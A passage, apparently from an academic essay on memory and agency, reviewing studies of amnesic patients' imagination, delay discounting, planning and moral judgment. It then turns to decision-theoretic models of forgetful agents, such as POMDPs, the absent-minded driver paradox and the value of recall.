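Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested the ability more formally in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007). They compared five amnesic men, all with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man heard ten short cues, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and had to invent a scene for each and describe it in as much detail as he could. Seven cues were ordinary settings, and three were events that might happen to him, such as something he might do the next weekend.

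The patients' imagined scenes averaged 27.54 out of 60 for overall richness, compared with 45.06 for the healthy men's. The patients could usually name things found on a beach or in a museum, but they said much less about where these things were. After each scene, both groups also chose statements describing what they had imagined, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". The patients tended to choose statements that described fragments.

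Forgetting during the task probably does not explain why the patients imagined scenes poorly. A card in front of each patient reminded him of the cue, the examiner checked that he still remembered the scene he was describing, and the patients did not repeat themselves. They were not simply short of ideas either, because one patient's scenes were no better when Hassabis and colleagues gave him photographs, sounds and smells to work with.

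The patients rated the task no harder than the healthy men did, and felt just as strongly that they were "there" in the scene. If these ratings are accurate, someone can have a poor picture of a future situation without noticing. This would make things worse for Gerrans and Kennett's judge, who decided to move to Malaysia without being able to imagine living there, because she might have believed she had imagined it well.

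The study was small, and the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who did not know, gave similar marks to a sample of the descriptions.

Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, found that six patients with memory impairment could imagine plausible events in the near future normally. Five had hippocampal damage, and one had much larger damage to the medial temporal lobes. All six had impaired memory for recent events, severely so in the patient with the larger damage.

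Part of the explanation may be that these patients could still recall events from the distant past. A man who remembers twenty summers at the seaside can use them to imagine the next one. By contrast, the men in the 2007 group had lost their memories of periods ranging from ten years to a whole lifetime. The instructions may also matter, because patients have tended to do better when they, rather than the experimenter, chose what to imagine. Other researchers have found that patients with worse memory for past events are also worse at imagining future ones. This fits the explanation based on surviving memories, but not the view that the hippocampus has no role in imagining.

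Researchers have not settled this disagreement. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* still lists severe difficulty in imagining the future among the usual effects of hippocampal damage. But an argument about agency needs only some people who clearly have this difficulty, so that one can ask what else they can do. K.C. is the clearest case.

One of the five men in the 2007 study, P01, showed the reverse and did as well as the healthy men. He had been an industrial biochemist until he contracted meningoencephalitis, an infection of the brain and its lining, at 34. He had virtually no reliable memories of events from any of four decades of his life. Yet he told the researchers that when someone asks him to imagine a scene, it comes "in an instant" and feels like a real space he can move around in.

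P01 can vividly imagine a future event, although he can recall almost nothing of his past and has lost about half the volume of his hippocampus on each side. In *Scene Construction in Amnesia*, Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire (2012) consider two explanations, that his remaining hippocampal tissue is sufficient or that people can construct scenes without the hippocampus. The choice between them matters for theories of the brain but less for the dispute about agency. On either explanation, P01 is, by Craver's method, a counterexample to the claim that people must be able to recollect their past in order to imagine their future.

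Amnesia often impairs both remembering the past and imagining the future, and this may be because patients have lost the ability to construct scenes, which people use for both. According to *The Hippocampus*, patients have trouble even with invented scenes that have no date and nothing to do with their own lives, so the problem cannot be only that they are unable to project themselves through time. *Identifying the Cognitive Processes Underpinning Hippocampal-Dependent Tasks* (Clark, Hotchin and colleagues, 2019) found support for this explanation in a large sample of volunteers. People who were better at recalling their own past also tended to be better at thinking about the future and at finding their way. Their ability to construct scenes statistically accounted for these connections, while their performance on memory tests did not. Such correlations cannot establish causation, but they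 make it risky to assume that forgetting the past is what prevents a patient from imagining the future.

### People injured early in life

K.C. and H.M. could draw on what they had learned before their injuries. People with developmental amnesia, whose hippocampus was damaged in infancy or childhood, grew up with poor episodic memory.

Jon is the best-studied of them. He was born at 26 weeks and needed a ventilator in his first weeks. He did well at school, and as an adult he had an IQ of 114. But he has trouble finding his way, forgets where things are normally kept, and usually cannot describe in detail what he did earlier in the day.

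Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis gave Jon, then 28, the same ten cues as the men in the 2007 study (*Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, 2010).

| Measure | Patients injured as adults (5) | Jon | Healthy men (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.54 | 42.80 | 45.06 |
| Statements about where things are (0 to 7) | 2.38 | 5.30 | 5.28 |
| Sensory descriptions (0 to 7) | 4.12 | 4.00 | 5.64 |
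| Thoughts, emotions and actions (0 to 7) | 2.76 | 4.90 | 5.52 |
| Coherence of the scene (−6 to 6) | 0.10 | 3.10 | 3.68 |
| Own sense of being there (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

Jon's scenes were about as rich and coherent as those of the healthy men, and only his sensory descriptions came close to being abnormally poor. His intelligence alone does not explain how well he did, because a patient of similar age and IQ who was injured as an adult scored only 20.30 for richness and −1.30 for coherence.

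But Jon does not seem to imagine things the way P01 does. He said he finds it difficult to see things in his mind's eye, that "it doesn't come automatically", and that he had worked on it a lot over the years. He starts from one point and fills in the details, and in daily life he does this only when he can't deal with a situation any other way. So he apparently makes most of his decisions without picturing anything.

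Other people with developmental amnesia have given mixed results. In 2011, Janine Cooper and colleagues reported that children with hippocampal damage were poor at recalling past events but could imagine new ones about as well as other children. Findings on a patient known as H.C. conflict. In 2010, Donna Kwan and colleagues found that she had difficulty imagining her future as well as remembering her past, but another team soon reported that she could imagine future events, in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*. Her brain is unlikely to have changed much between the two studies, so it seems more likely that the result depends on how researchers ask for a scene and how they score it. This is a reason for caution about every result of this kind.

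These cases show that a person can learn to foresee and imagine events despite having had poor episodic memory since childhood. As with learning facts, they leave open whether someone with no episodic memory at all could do so, because Jon can recollect a few events from his life. When he does, the remaining tissue in his hippocampus is active on both sides.

### Working out what would happen

An agent who cannot picture an outcome may still be able to work it out. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, tested this with tasks about how events might have turned out differently. To think that a car would not have crashed if the driver had left ten minutes later, a person has to take a sequence of events apart, change one element and work out what follows. People with hippocampal damage and amnesia did about as well as healthy people on two such tasks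 that did not draw on personal memories. They could add elements, recombine them and change the order of events to arrive at plausible alternatives.

This is very close to what the woman in the kitchen had to do when she compared closing the valve with running away. It also bears on Vicentini de Medeiros's claim that moral agents must be able to imagine what would have happened if they had chosen differently. People with amnesia can evidently do this for a story they are given, but they would find it much harder for a choice they made last year, because someone would first have to tell them what they chose and what came of it.

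Knowledge of facts can help people think about the future too. Craver and colleagues report that D.B., who could not imagine his own future, could still talk sensibly about what might happen in the wider world. In *Compromised future thinking*, a study of people with temporal lobe epilepsy, the healthy volunteers who were good at thinking about the future also tended to be good at recalling facts about their own lives. This suggests that people with good memories draw on more than remembered episodes when they imagine their futures.

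Some patients with medial temporal lobe damage, however, have also had difficulty with impersonal questions about the future, so factual foresight is not always intact in amnesia. The experimenter also supplied the situation in the counterfactual tasks, whereas in ordinary life a person has to notice that there is a decision to make and think of the options. We can infer little from the patients' good performance about whether they would do this unprompted.

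### Choosing between money now and money later

Foreseeing an outcome is of little use to someone who does not care about it. Psychologists measure how much people care about later outcomes by offering them, for example, $100 in a year or a smaller sum today. They vary the smaller sum until the person finds the two offers about equally attractive. Most people accept less than $100 to have the money now, and they accept less still as the delay grows. This is delay discounting, and a common formula for it is:

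V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of the delayed reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply she discounts. If D is in months and k is 0.05, then $100 in a year is worth 100 / (1 + 0.05 × 12), or $62.50. She will turn down $60 today but take $70. For someone with a k of 0.5, the same $100 is worth about $14, and for someone with a k of 0, the delay makes no difference.

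Kwan and colleagues tested K.C. in 2012 and found that he would wait for a later reward if it was big enough. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, his choices fell well within the range of 18 healthy people. If he had been stuck in the present, next year would have meant nothing to him and his k should have been very high. If he had lived without any sense of time, he should have ignored the delay and always taken the larger sum, which would have given him a k of 0. His choices fit neither prediction.

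In 2013 the same group added three more patients, D.G., D.A. and H.C., none of whom chose differently from healthy people of similar age. On the questionnaire about attitudes to time, they also scored at or below the low end of the normal range for living for present pleasure and for fatalism, the belief that one's actions will not change one's future. Shayna Rosenbaum, Craver and colleagues later looked for risky or impulsive behaviour in one person with episodic amnesia and, according to the title of their 2016 paper, found no evidence of it.

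H.C.'s result is particularly useful because her amnesia began in early life. She must have learned to value later rewards with the same poor memory for events that she has now, whereas K.C.'s choices might have rested on what he had learned about money and waiting before his accident.

In terms of the five conditions proposed as sufficient for agency, these patients represented two options, knew what would follow from each and ranked the results by what they valued. K.C. did this although he could not imagine any event in his future. His case is strong evidence against the claim that people must picture the future to give weight to it.

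Comparing K.C. with 18 other people could reveal a large difference in how much they valued the future but could easily have missed a modest one, so the result does not show that he valued it exactly as much as they did. The rewards were also hypothetical, so he did not have to spend the next year without the money he had turned down. Moreover, anyone can see that $2,000 is more than $1,500 without imagining how to spend it, but a woman deciding whether to live far from her children has no such figure for how much she will mind. Gerrans and Kennett could therefore accept all these results and still predict that people without mental time travel will decide badly about marriage, work and where to live, which nobody has tested in a comparable way.

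Imagining the future can influence such choices in healthy people, who become more willing to wait if they first think about a particular future event, such as a holiday they could spend the money on. In 2015, two groups tested whether the same is true of people with amnesia and got different results. Daniela Palombo, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie found that imagining a future event made healthy people more patient but not patients with medial temporal lobe damage. Kwan and colleagues found that reminding amnesic patients of personal future events could make them more patient, even though they imagined those events poorly. Perhaps a reminder of a future event is enough to make some people more patient, whether or not they can picture it.

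Even if Palombo and her colleagues are right, their participants with amnesia lacked only a way of becoming more patient than usual. They did not discount future rewards more steeply than other people. An ordinary person with a poor visual imagination has a similar limitation, and few people would say that such a person is less of an agent.

Craver and colleagues also describe an experiment on regret. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. If she cares only about how good each outcome is and how likely it is, then $3,000 must be worth more to her than 0.8 times what $4,000 is worth. She should then still prefer the $3,000 when both chances are divided by four, to 25% for $3,000 and 20% for $4,000. But many people who take the certain $3,000 switch to the $4,000 in the second choice. Such reversals are known as the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice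 Allais.

One explanation of the Allais effect is that people foresee how much they would regret giving up a guaranteed $3,000 and ending up with nothing. In the second choice they will probably get nothing whatever they do, so they have less to regret. K.C. was as susceptible to the effect as healthy people, and Craver and colleagues take this as some evidence that he was sensitive to possible regret.

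The inference is shaky because the Allais effect has other explanations. For instance, people may give extra weight to certainty without thinking about how they will feel later. If so, K.C.'s choices show that he treated certainty as other people do, but not that he anticipated regret. He could not name a single regret when Rosenbaum interviewed him, which makes this explanation at least as plausible as anticipated regret.

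### Learning from results

In the money experiments, the researchers told K.C. what each option would bring. Amnesia does more harm when people have to find this out by trying the options, as they often do.

The best-known test is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such heavy penalties that she loses $250 on average over ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but have smaller penalties, so she gains $250 on average over ten cards. Nobody tells her how the decks differ, but healthy people usually begin to prefer the better ones well before they have drawn a hundred cards.

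In 2006, Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues gave the task to 11 patients with amnesia, and nine of them chose no better than chance. The patients' skin showed the usual signs of arousal when they lost money, so they were not indifferent to losing, but they did not seem to connect the losses with particular decks. Rupa Gupta and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with amnesia from hippocampal damage also did not come to prefer the better decks. But Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans (2006) described a profoundly amnesic patient, S.L., who learned to choose well and kept some of this learning between sessions.

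S.L. may have learned the way Claparède's patient learned not to shake his hand, by acquiring a feeling about something without remembering where it came from. The damage also differed between patients, and five of the 11 in the 2006 study had injuries to the front of the brain that might have impaired their choices even with good memory. With so few patients, it is hard to say more about why S.L. succeeded where most of the others failed.

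Neither result bears very directly on whether foresight requires memory. If S.L. avoided the bad decks because of a vague unease, that was useful learning but not foresight as defined here, since S.L. did not have to represent what the decks would pay. The patients who failed may have been able to act on foresight if someone had given them the information. If the experimenter had written the average result on each deck, their choice would have been much like K.C.'s choice between two sums of money, which he made perfectly well. The failures do show that someone who cannot form new memories depends on other people, or on notes, to find out what her options lead to in a new situation.

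In one version of the two-choice tasks that test for model-based planning, the player first chooses between two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but about three flights in ten go to the other one. On each planet she makes a second choice, which may win a reward, and the chances of winning slowly change. Suppose she takes the red rocket, lands on the planet it rarely goes to and wins. If she repeats whatever has just worked, she will take the red rocket again, but if she uses a model, she will take the blue one because it is more likely to return her to the planet where she won.

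In 2019, Oliver Vikbladh and colleagues gave a task with this structure to healthy people and to epilepsy patients who had had part of one temporal lobe, including hippocampal tissue, removed as treatment. The patients relied less on a model than the healthy people, and those who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned worse, even after the researchers accounted for the total amount of brain tissue lost.

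This is the best evidence that hippocampal damage can impair planning itself, not only memory of plans. It counts against the idea that the woman in the kitchen could lose her memory and still plan as well as ever for ten minutes. But these patients had surgery on one side only and did not have severe amnesia, so their planning was not impaired by the loss of episodic memory that K.C. suffered. They could also still plan to some extent. And the task is much more demanding than closing a valve, since the player has to keep track of changing probabilities over a couple of hundred trials.

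### Judging right and wrong

If Gerrans and Kennett (2010) are right that people need mental time travel to make moral judgments, patients like K.C. should not be able to make them. In *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia*, Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016) gave patients with hippocampal damage a standard set of moral dilemmas. In a typical dilemma of this kind, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would push him. Others think it wrong to use a man this way, even to save five lives.

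Healthy people reject the harmful action more often when they vividly imagine doing it themselves than when they consider it from a distance. The patients in the 2016 study, who lack episodic thought about the past or future, also made moral judgments, and vivid personal imagining shifted those judgments in the same direction. This suggests that the difference does not come from episodic thought.

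Hunsberger, Keane and Verfaellie (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, found more of a difference. They asked amnesic patients with medial temporal lobe damage, and a comparison group, whether a harmful action would be acceptable if it brought about a greater good. The patients were less willing to accept the harmful action, and they rated the actions as more emotionally intense. Wording the question personally made no difference to either group. The researchers had expected the groups to differ only with personal wording, since it should encourage people to simulate the situation.

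Hunsberger and colleagues conclude that people need episodic simulation to evaluate an action's consequences in advance. But the dilemma itself states the outcome, so the patients did not have to predict that the five would live. They may have understood this and rejected the action because the thought of it upset them more. The one patient who was not less willing to accept the harm fits this reading, because that person's injury extended into both amygdalae, which are important for emotional reactions.

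The patients made moral judgments on either reading. Many philosophers with excellent memories also refuse to push the man, and it would be odd to call that a defect in their moral agency. The results therefore undermine most of the 2010 claim as it applies to actual people. They suggest at most that amnesia changes how people weigh harms against benefits. But the tram case asks patients to judge someone else's emergency, and their judgment doesn't commit them to doing anything later.

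### Carrying out a plan

Researchers disagree about whether amnesia impairs imagination, and they find little sign that it stops people from valuing the future. They agree that it makes plans hard to carry out. Jon, one of three young patients studied by Vargha-Khadem and colleagues, could describe a possible event for the coming weekend about as richly as other men. But all three patients needed reminders even for weekly appointments.

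In the laboratory, psychologists test prospective memory by keeping people busy with one task and asking them to do something else when a certain cue appears, such as pressing a key whenever they see the name of an animal. Mareike Altgassen and colleagues (2016) gave such a test to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients did worse than healthy people, but making the cue more conspicuous helped them, so at least part of their difficulty was noticing when to act. Because Korsakoff's syndrome often affects attention and self-control as well as memory, amnesia may have been only part of the cause.

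These tests last minutes. Better evidence about plans that span days comes from attempts to help people in everyday life. In 2001, Barbara Wilson and colleagues reported a randomised trial of a pager that sent people short reminders, such as to take their medicine or prepare a meal. The trial involved 143 people with memory or planning problems, mostly from brain injuries. More than 80% of them were significantly more successful in carrying out everyday tasks with the pager than before they had it.

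If these people had lost the ability to act for a later goal, a line of text should not have restored it. Most of them were evidently able and willing to do what the message said when it reached them at the right moment, as we would expect if their main problem was bringing the plan to mind. But the trial included many people whose memory was far better than H.M.'s, and it did not show whether they resumed an earlier decision when they read the message or made a new one. Grünbaum would say that only resuming the earlier decision preserves a commitment, though the difference hardly matters for practical tasks such as taking a tablet at eight o'clock.

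A pager depends on someone else to send the messages. J.C., who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage while he was a student, eventually ran a system of his own. He, Wilson and Evelyn Hughes described it in 1997. Over several years he learned to rely on an alarm watch, a Dictaphone and a diary, and to copy information from one to another every day. He lived alone and kept his own small business going, which is a long project, although he could not remember the day before.

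J.C. was unusually able and had a great deal of help from his family and therapists. Many people with amnesia never learn to use a diary, often because they forget to look at it. His success depended on habits, which draw on procedural memory, and amnesia usually spares procedural memory. Eva Svoboda and colleagues (2012) used this in training ten people with moderate to severe memory impairment to use a phone or a pocket computer. The participants practised each step of entering an appointment until it became a skill, and all ten became better at remembering what they had to do in daily life. So these people did have persistent memory of a kind that mattered to their plans, because it led them to check the calendar, where they could read what they had to do.

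This is good evidence that people can carry out long plans without episodic memory of making them. It does not show that anyone could do so without any lasting memory, since a patient who also could not form new habits would have no reason to pick up the phone.

The most extreme case in the literature seems at first to go further. The German psychiatrist Gustav Störring described a man, Mr B., who after gas poisoning could apparently remember nothing for longer than about two seconds. Yet Mr B. once fled from the hospital. If he had forgotten his purpose every two seconds, he should have stopped along the way because he no longer knew where he was going.

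He may not have needed to remember his purpose. If he was frightened or unhappy, each glimpse of the ward could have given him the same wish to get out, and he could have made one short decision after another. His mood could have helped to keep those decisions consistent. In 2010, Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed sad films to five patients with hippocampal damage and found that the sadness lasted after the patients had forgotten the films. On this explanation, Mr B.'s feelings and the sight of the hospital corridor prompted each step of his flight, as the half-built shelves prompted each step in building the bookcase.

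But Störring may have been wrong about the case. Other psychiatrists questioned whether the gas had caused Mr B.'s memory loss and suspected a psychological disorder. Craver and Ben Graham have translated Störring's 1936 report and subtitled a restored film of the patient, and with Rosenbaum they reexamined the case in 2014. Mr B.'s escape from the hospital is itself a reason for doubt, since the simplest explanation is that he remembered for more than two seconds that he wanted to leave.

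## What forgetting costs a planner in decision theory

Mr B. could have fled the hospital without remembering why, as long as what he saw and felt at each moment was enough to determine his next step. Decision theorists have worked out when an agent can rely on its present situation alone to choose what to do next, and how much it can lose when it can't.

### When the present state is enough

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It describes an agent that acts in a series of steps, and it has five parts:

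- the states the world can be in, written s
- the actions open to the agent, written a
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s
- the reward R(s, a) that the agent can expect from that action
- the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less

The Markov assumption is that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached that state.

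A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can depend on everything that has happened so far. But *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) cites a standard result that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, doesn't randomise, and stays the same over time.

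The reason is fairly simple. Suppose the man with the bookcase finds two shelves up this morning. He may have put up both yesterday, or one yesterday and one last week. The same work remains either way, and the finished bookcase is worth the same to him. If carrying on is best after one of these histories, it is also best after the other, so remembering which one occurred cannot help him choose. In symbols, the best total he can expect from state s is

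V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where Σ means adding up over all the possible next states. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the past. The agent takes whichever action makes the bracket largest, as in the model-based choice rule.

A planner who can see the whole state therefore loses nothing by forgetting how she got there. But this is largely true by definition, because Singh and colleagues use "state" to mean all the information that makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future. If the glue on one shelf is still wet and the man cannot see that, the number of shelves is only part of the state, and remembering when he applied the glue would help him.

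The result also assumes that the agent's rewards and discounting stay fixed, so it does not apply to the woman with the tax form. An agent with a "memoryless" policy still has to remember the policy itself.

### Hiding part of the state

Suppose an agent enters a room where a sign points left or right, with equal probability. It then walks into a second room, which always looks the same and has an exit on each side. It succeeds if it turns the way the sign pointed.

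In the second room the world can be in two states, one for each direction of the sign, and the agent cannot tell them apart. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent chooses actions based on its observations because it may not be able to see the state.

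An agent without memory has to follow the same rule in the second room whatever the sign said. If it turns left with probability q, its chance of success is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

so no choice of q does better than any other. With one bit of memory, enough to store "left" or "right", it succeeds every time. It also succeeds every time without any internal memory if it chalks an arrow on the second room's wall as it comes through the door, while it can still see the sign. The two states then look different, and the present scene is enough again.

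Even with perfect foresight, the memoryless agent fails half the time. Standing in front of the sign, it can represent both exits, know where each leads, prefer the right one and plan to take it. The woman in the kitchen had an easier task because the smell of gas stayed in the room until she had dealt with it. Her kitchen on Thursday is more like the second room, since it looks the same whether or not she has decided to call the plumber.

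In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a similar problem in which a cart has to drive to a loading point, pick up a load and bring it back. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, so halfway along the track it cannot tell which way to go. One bit of external memory solves this. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit and drives left. Peshkin and colleagues note that with enough bits, a policy based only on the current observation and the bits can be as good as any.

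If writing a bit to external memory takes a separate action, the cart loses a step each time it writes one. Otherwise, a mark on the wall and a trace in the head are mathematically equivalent. The model measures only how often the agent turns the right way, so it has no counterpart to Grünbaum's question of whether a person who follows a note is resuming a decision or making a new one.

Losing one bit halves the chance of success in the two-room task, but it can do much more harm when the agent has to act repeatedly. Singh and colleagues describe a world with two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it where it is. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, their formulas give the following totals.

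| Agent | What it does | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | Takes the right action every time | 10 |
| Remembers its last action | Alternates A and B | 8 or 10 |
| No memory, may randomise | Tosses a coin at each step | 0 on average |
| No memory, fixed rule | Always takes the same action | −8 at best |

The agent in the second row gets 8 if its first action is wrong, because it loses 1 and is right from then on. An agent that always takes the same action is right at most once and then wrong forever. Raising R can make the gaps arbitrarily large, so Singh and colleagues reject the hope that performance will decline only gently as an agent becomes less able to tell states apart.

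The coin does better than any fixed rule here, although randomising never helps in an MDP. When the agent has to treat two situations alike and they call for opposite actions, the coin makes it right half the time, while a fixed rule makes it wrong nearly always. A clock would help even more, since the agent could take A on even minutes and B on odd ones without remembering anything it had done.

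Hidden states also interfere with learning. Singh and colleagues consider a common algorithm that estimates a situation's value from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next situation. Suppose two starting points lead to rooms that look identical, but only one room reliably leads to a reward. The algorithm will give both starting points the same value, because it uses a single estimate for the two rooms.

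### The absent-minded driver

In these examples forgetting only lowers the agent's payoff, but in a better-known one it also seems to give the agent a reason to doubt its plan. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home (a payoff of 4), the first leads to a disastrous area (0), and if he drives past both he has to spend the night in a motel (1). The junctions look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

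With a normal memory he would drive past the first junction, exit at the second and get 4. Without it, he has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, but he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

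The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. The payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3, or 4/3. His best plan is therefore to continue two times out of three, which earns him a third of what he would get if he could remember.

Now he reaches a junction, as he knew he would, and thinks again. Every trip takes him to the first junction and two trips in three take him on to the second, so three out of five of his visits to a junction are visits to the first. He therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being there. If he adopts a new p for this junction and any later one, his expected payoff is

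3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − p) + p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when p is 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 1.6. His preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing he did not expect, but he now seems to have a reason to exit more often.

If he regularly followed this reasoning, he would do worse. Continuing with probability 1/3 averages 1 a trip, the same as always going to the motel. The new rule would also change how likely he was to be at the first junction, so he would want to revise it again. The only rule he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

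Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and at the junction, but that there is no paradox. Their argument is that he can decide only what to do at the junction where he is. He has to take his behaviour at the other one as given, while recognising that whatever reasoning he follows here he will also follow there. So suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction. His two options are then worth:

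- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since they are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper, but they do not accept it as the only correct way to reason. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should treat a change of mind now as no evidence of what he will do a few minutes later in identical circumstances. The question is reasonable, because he knows he thinks the same way at both junctions. But if his choice here is evidence about the junction ahead, it is also evidence about the one he may have passed. The calculation that favoured 1/3 applies the evidence in only one direction, because it counts the new rule's effect on later junctions but leaves his belief about where he is unchanged.

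The reply also depends on the figure of 3/5. The driver could instead divide the probability of each whole trip equally among the junctions on it. This gives a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first junction. Exiting is then worth about 1.33 and continuing about 1.67, so he would again want to change his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone who forms beliefs in this second way will accept bets that lose money on average. Suppose a fair coin sends a driver down a road with one junction or a road with two. At any junction, he thinks the two roads are equally likely, so he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. If someone offers him the bet at every junction, he wins $1.10 on the short road but loses $2 on the long one. This is a good reason to prefer the first way of counting, though Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view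 about which is right.

Reaching a junction changes the driver's beliefs even though he expected to reach it. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* reports a remark by Grove and Halpern that the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for the rest of his trip while in the bar but would refuse it at the first junction. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry also hold that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change without new information. Similarly, Hedden's traveller to Shangri La becomes less sure of her route when she enters the city.

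The dispute about the junction has little effect on what the driver should do. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves think it obvious that he should commit to the plan he made in the bar. They must be right as far as average payoff is concerned, because no other rule he could follow at both junctions earns as much.

### How much recall is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, compare problems like these by dividing the payoff a player gets with perfect recall by the payoff without it. This ratio, the "value of recall", is 3 for the driver playing as well as he can (4 divided by 4/3) and 2 in the two-room task (1 divided by ½).

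In the games Berker and colleagues study, perfect recall restores only what the player once knew. In one game, her best payoff is 2/3 when she forgets and 3/2 when she remembers everything. It would be 2 if someone also told her the result of a chance event she had never observed, but Berker and colleagues do not count that gain as a benefit of memory.

They show that when a single player plays as well as possible, forgetting can lower the payoff in only two ways. One is absent-mindedness, in which she may face what looks like the same situation more than once, as the driver does. The other is chance, as when a random sign points left or right and she forgets which way it pointed. If a problem involves neither, the value of recall is exactly 1. She loses nothing even if she forgets every move she has made, because she can decide her moves in advance.

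For absent-mindedness without chance, they also calculate a limit on how much recall can be worth. To get home, the driver has to continue once and exit once at junctions that look the same. Each action makes up half of what he does at junctions on that route, so he can imitate the route by tossing a fair coin at each junction. He then gets home with probability ½ × ½, or ¼. Berker and colleagues call this the absentmindedness coefficient, α, and their bound is

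value of recall ≤ 1/α

Getting home pays 4, and a driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit gets home with probability ¼, so his expected payoff is at least 1. Perfect recall cannot give him more than 4, so it cannot multiply his payoff by more than 4. The actual factor is 3, because he sometimes reaches the motel, which is also worth something, and because continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit is better than tossing a fair coin.

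In other problems, the loss from forgetting can be calculated exactly. Suppose a man has to choose left five times and then right five times, and any mistake leaves him with nothing. He can always succeed if he remembers his earlier choices, but if his memory is reset before every choice, his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which gives him a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. A counter on the wall showing how many choices he had made would let him succeed every time, even with the resets.

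Forgetting can make planning harder as well as less rewarding. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that a forgetful agent has more trouble coordinating its present actions with its actions at other times, so ideas from multiplayer games apply even to an agent acting alone. Berker and colleagues report that finding the best strategy for such an agent is hard in general, and they prove that computing the value of recall is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow. It may therefore be very difficult for someone to work out which of her memory lapses are worth fixing.

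A better memory can hurt the person who has it when other people are involved. Berker and colleagues imagine that Alice is considering letting Bobble invest her money after a free trial. If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, cheating is risky because Alice might catch him before he has the money. He therefore has reason to be honest throughout, and Alice can trust him. If he has perfect recall, he will behave well during the trial and steal the money afterwards. Alice foresees this and turns him down, which leaves both of them worse off. Better memory cannot hurt a player who acts alone and plays as well as possible, because she can ignore anything she remembers.

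### Remembering the plan

The driver forgets where he is but remembers what he decided in the bar. Theorists usually assume that a player remembers her own strategy, but the standard model doesn't specify whether she does. It specifies which situations she can tell apart. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a model by Joseph Halpern that represents a player's knowledge of her strategy separately, and they say his is the only paper in the debate that tries to enrich the standard model in this way.

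A driver who had also forgotten his plan could sometimes reconstruct it. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues for describing such problems so that no player faces two situations that look the same to them on one path. In his version, as Piccione and Rubinstein explain it, nobody plans in the bar, and two agents with the same interests each handle one junction without knowing which. If they have to behave alike, the only stable rule is to continue with probability 2/3. The driver could therefore work out the right rule at a junction from the payoffs alone.

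A planner who forgets an earlier choice can still act consistently with it if one plan has the highest payoff. Suppose a woman has to press a red or a blue button in the morning and again in the afternoon, and by the afternoon she has forgotten which one she pressed. She gets 2 for pressing red twice, 1 for pressing blue twice and nothing for a mixture. In the afternoon she can work out that red was the sensible choice and press it again. But if pressing blue twice also gets her 2, she can no longer work out which button she chose, and a fresh decision will match the old one only half the time.

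On Berker and colleagues' measure, recall has no value in either version, because she could decide on red before she starts. But to benefit, she has to remember that decision until the afternoon, write it down, or have a standing habit such as always pressing red. This lends some support to the view that plans need a lasting memory of commitments. A forgotten decision is hardest to reconstruct when the reasons were evenly balanced, because thinking the matter through again won't reveal which option was chosen.

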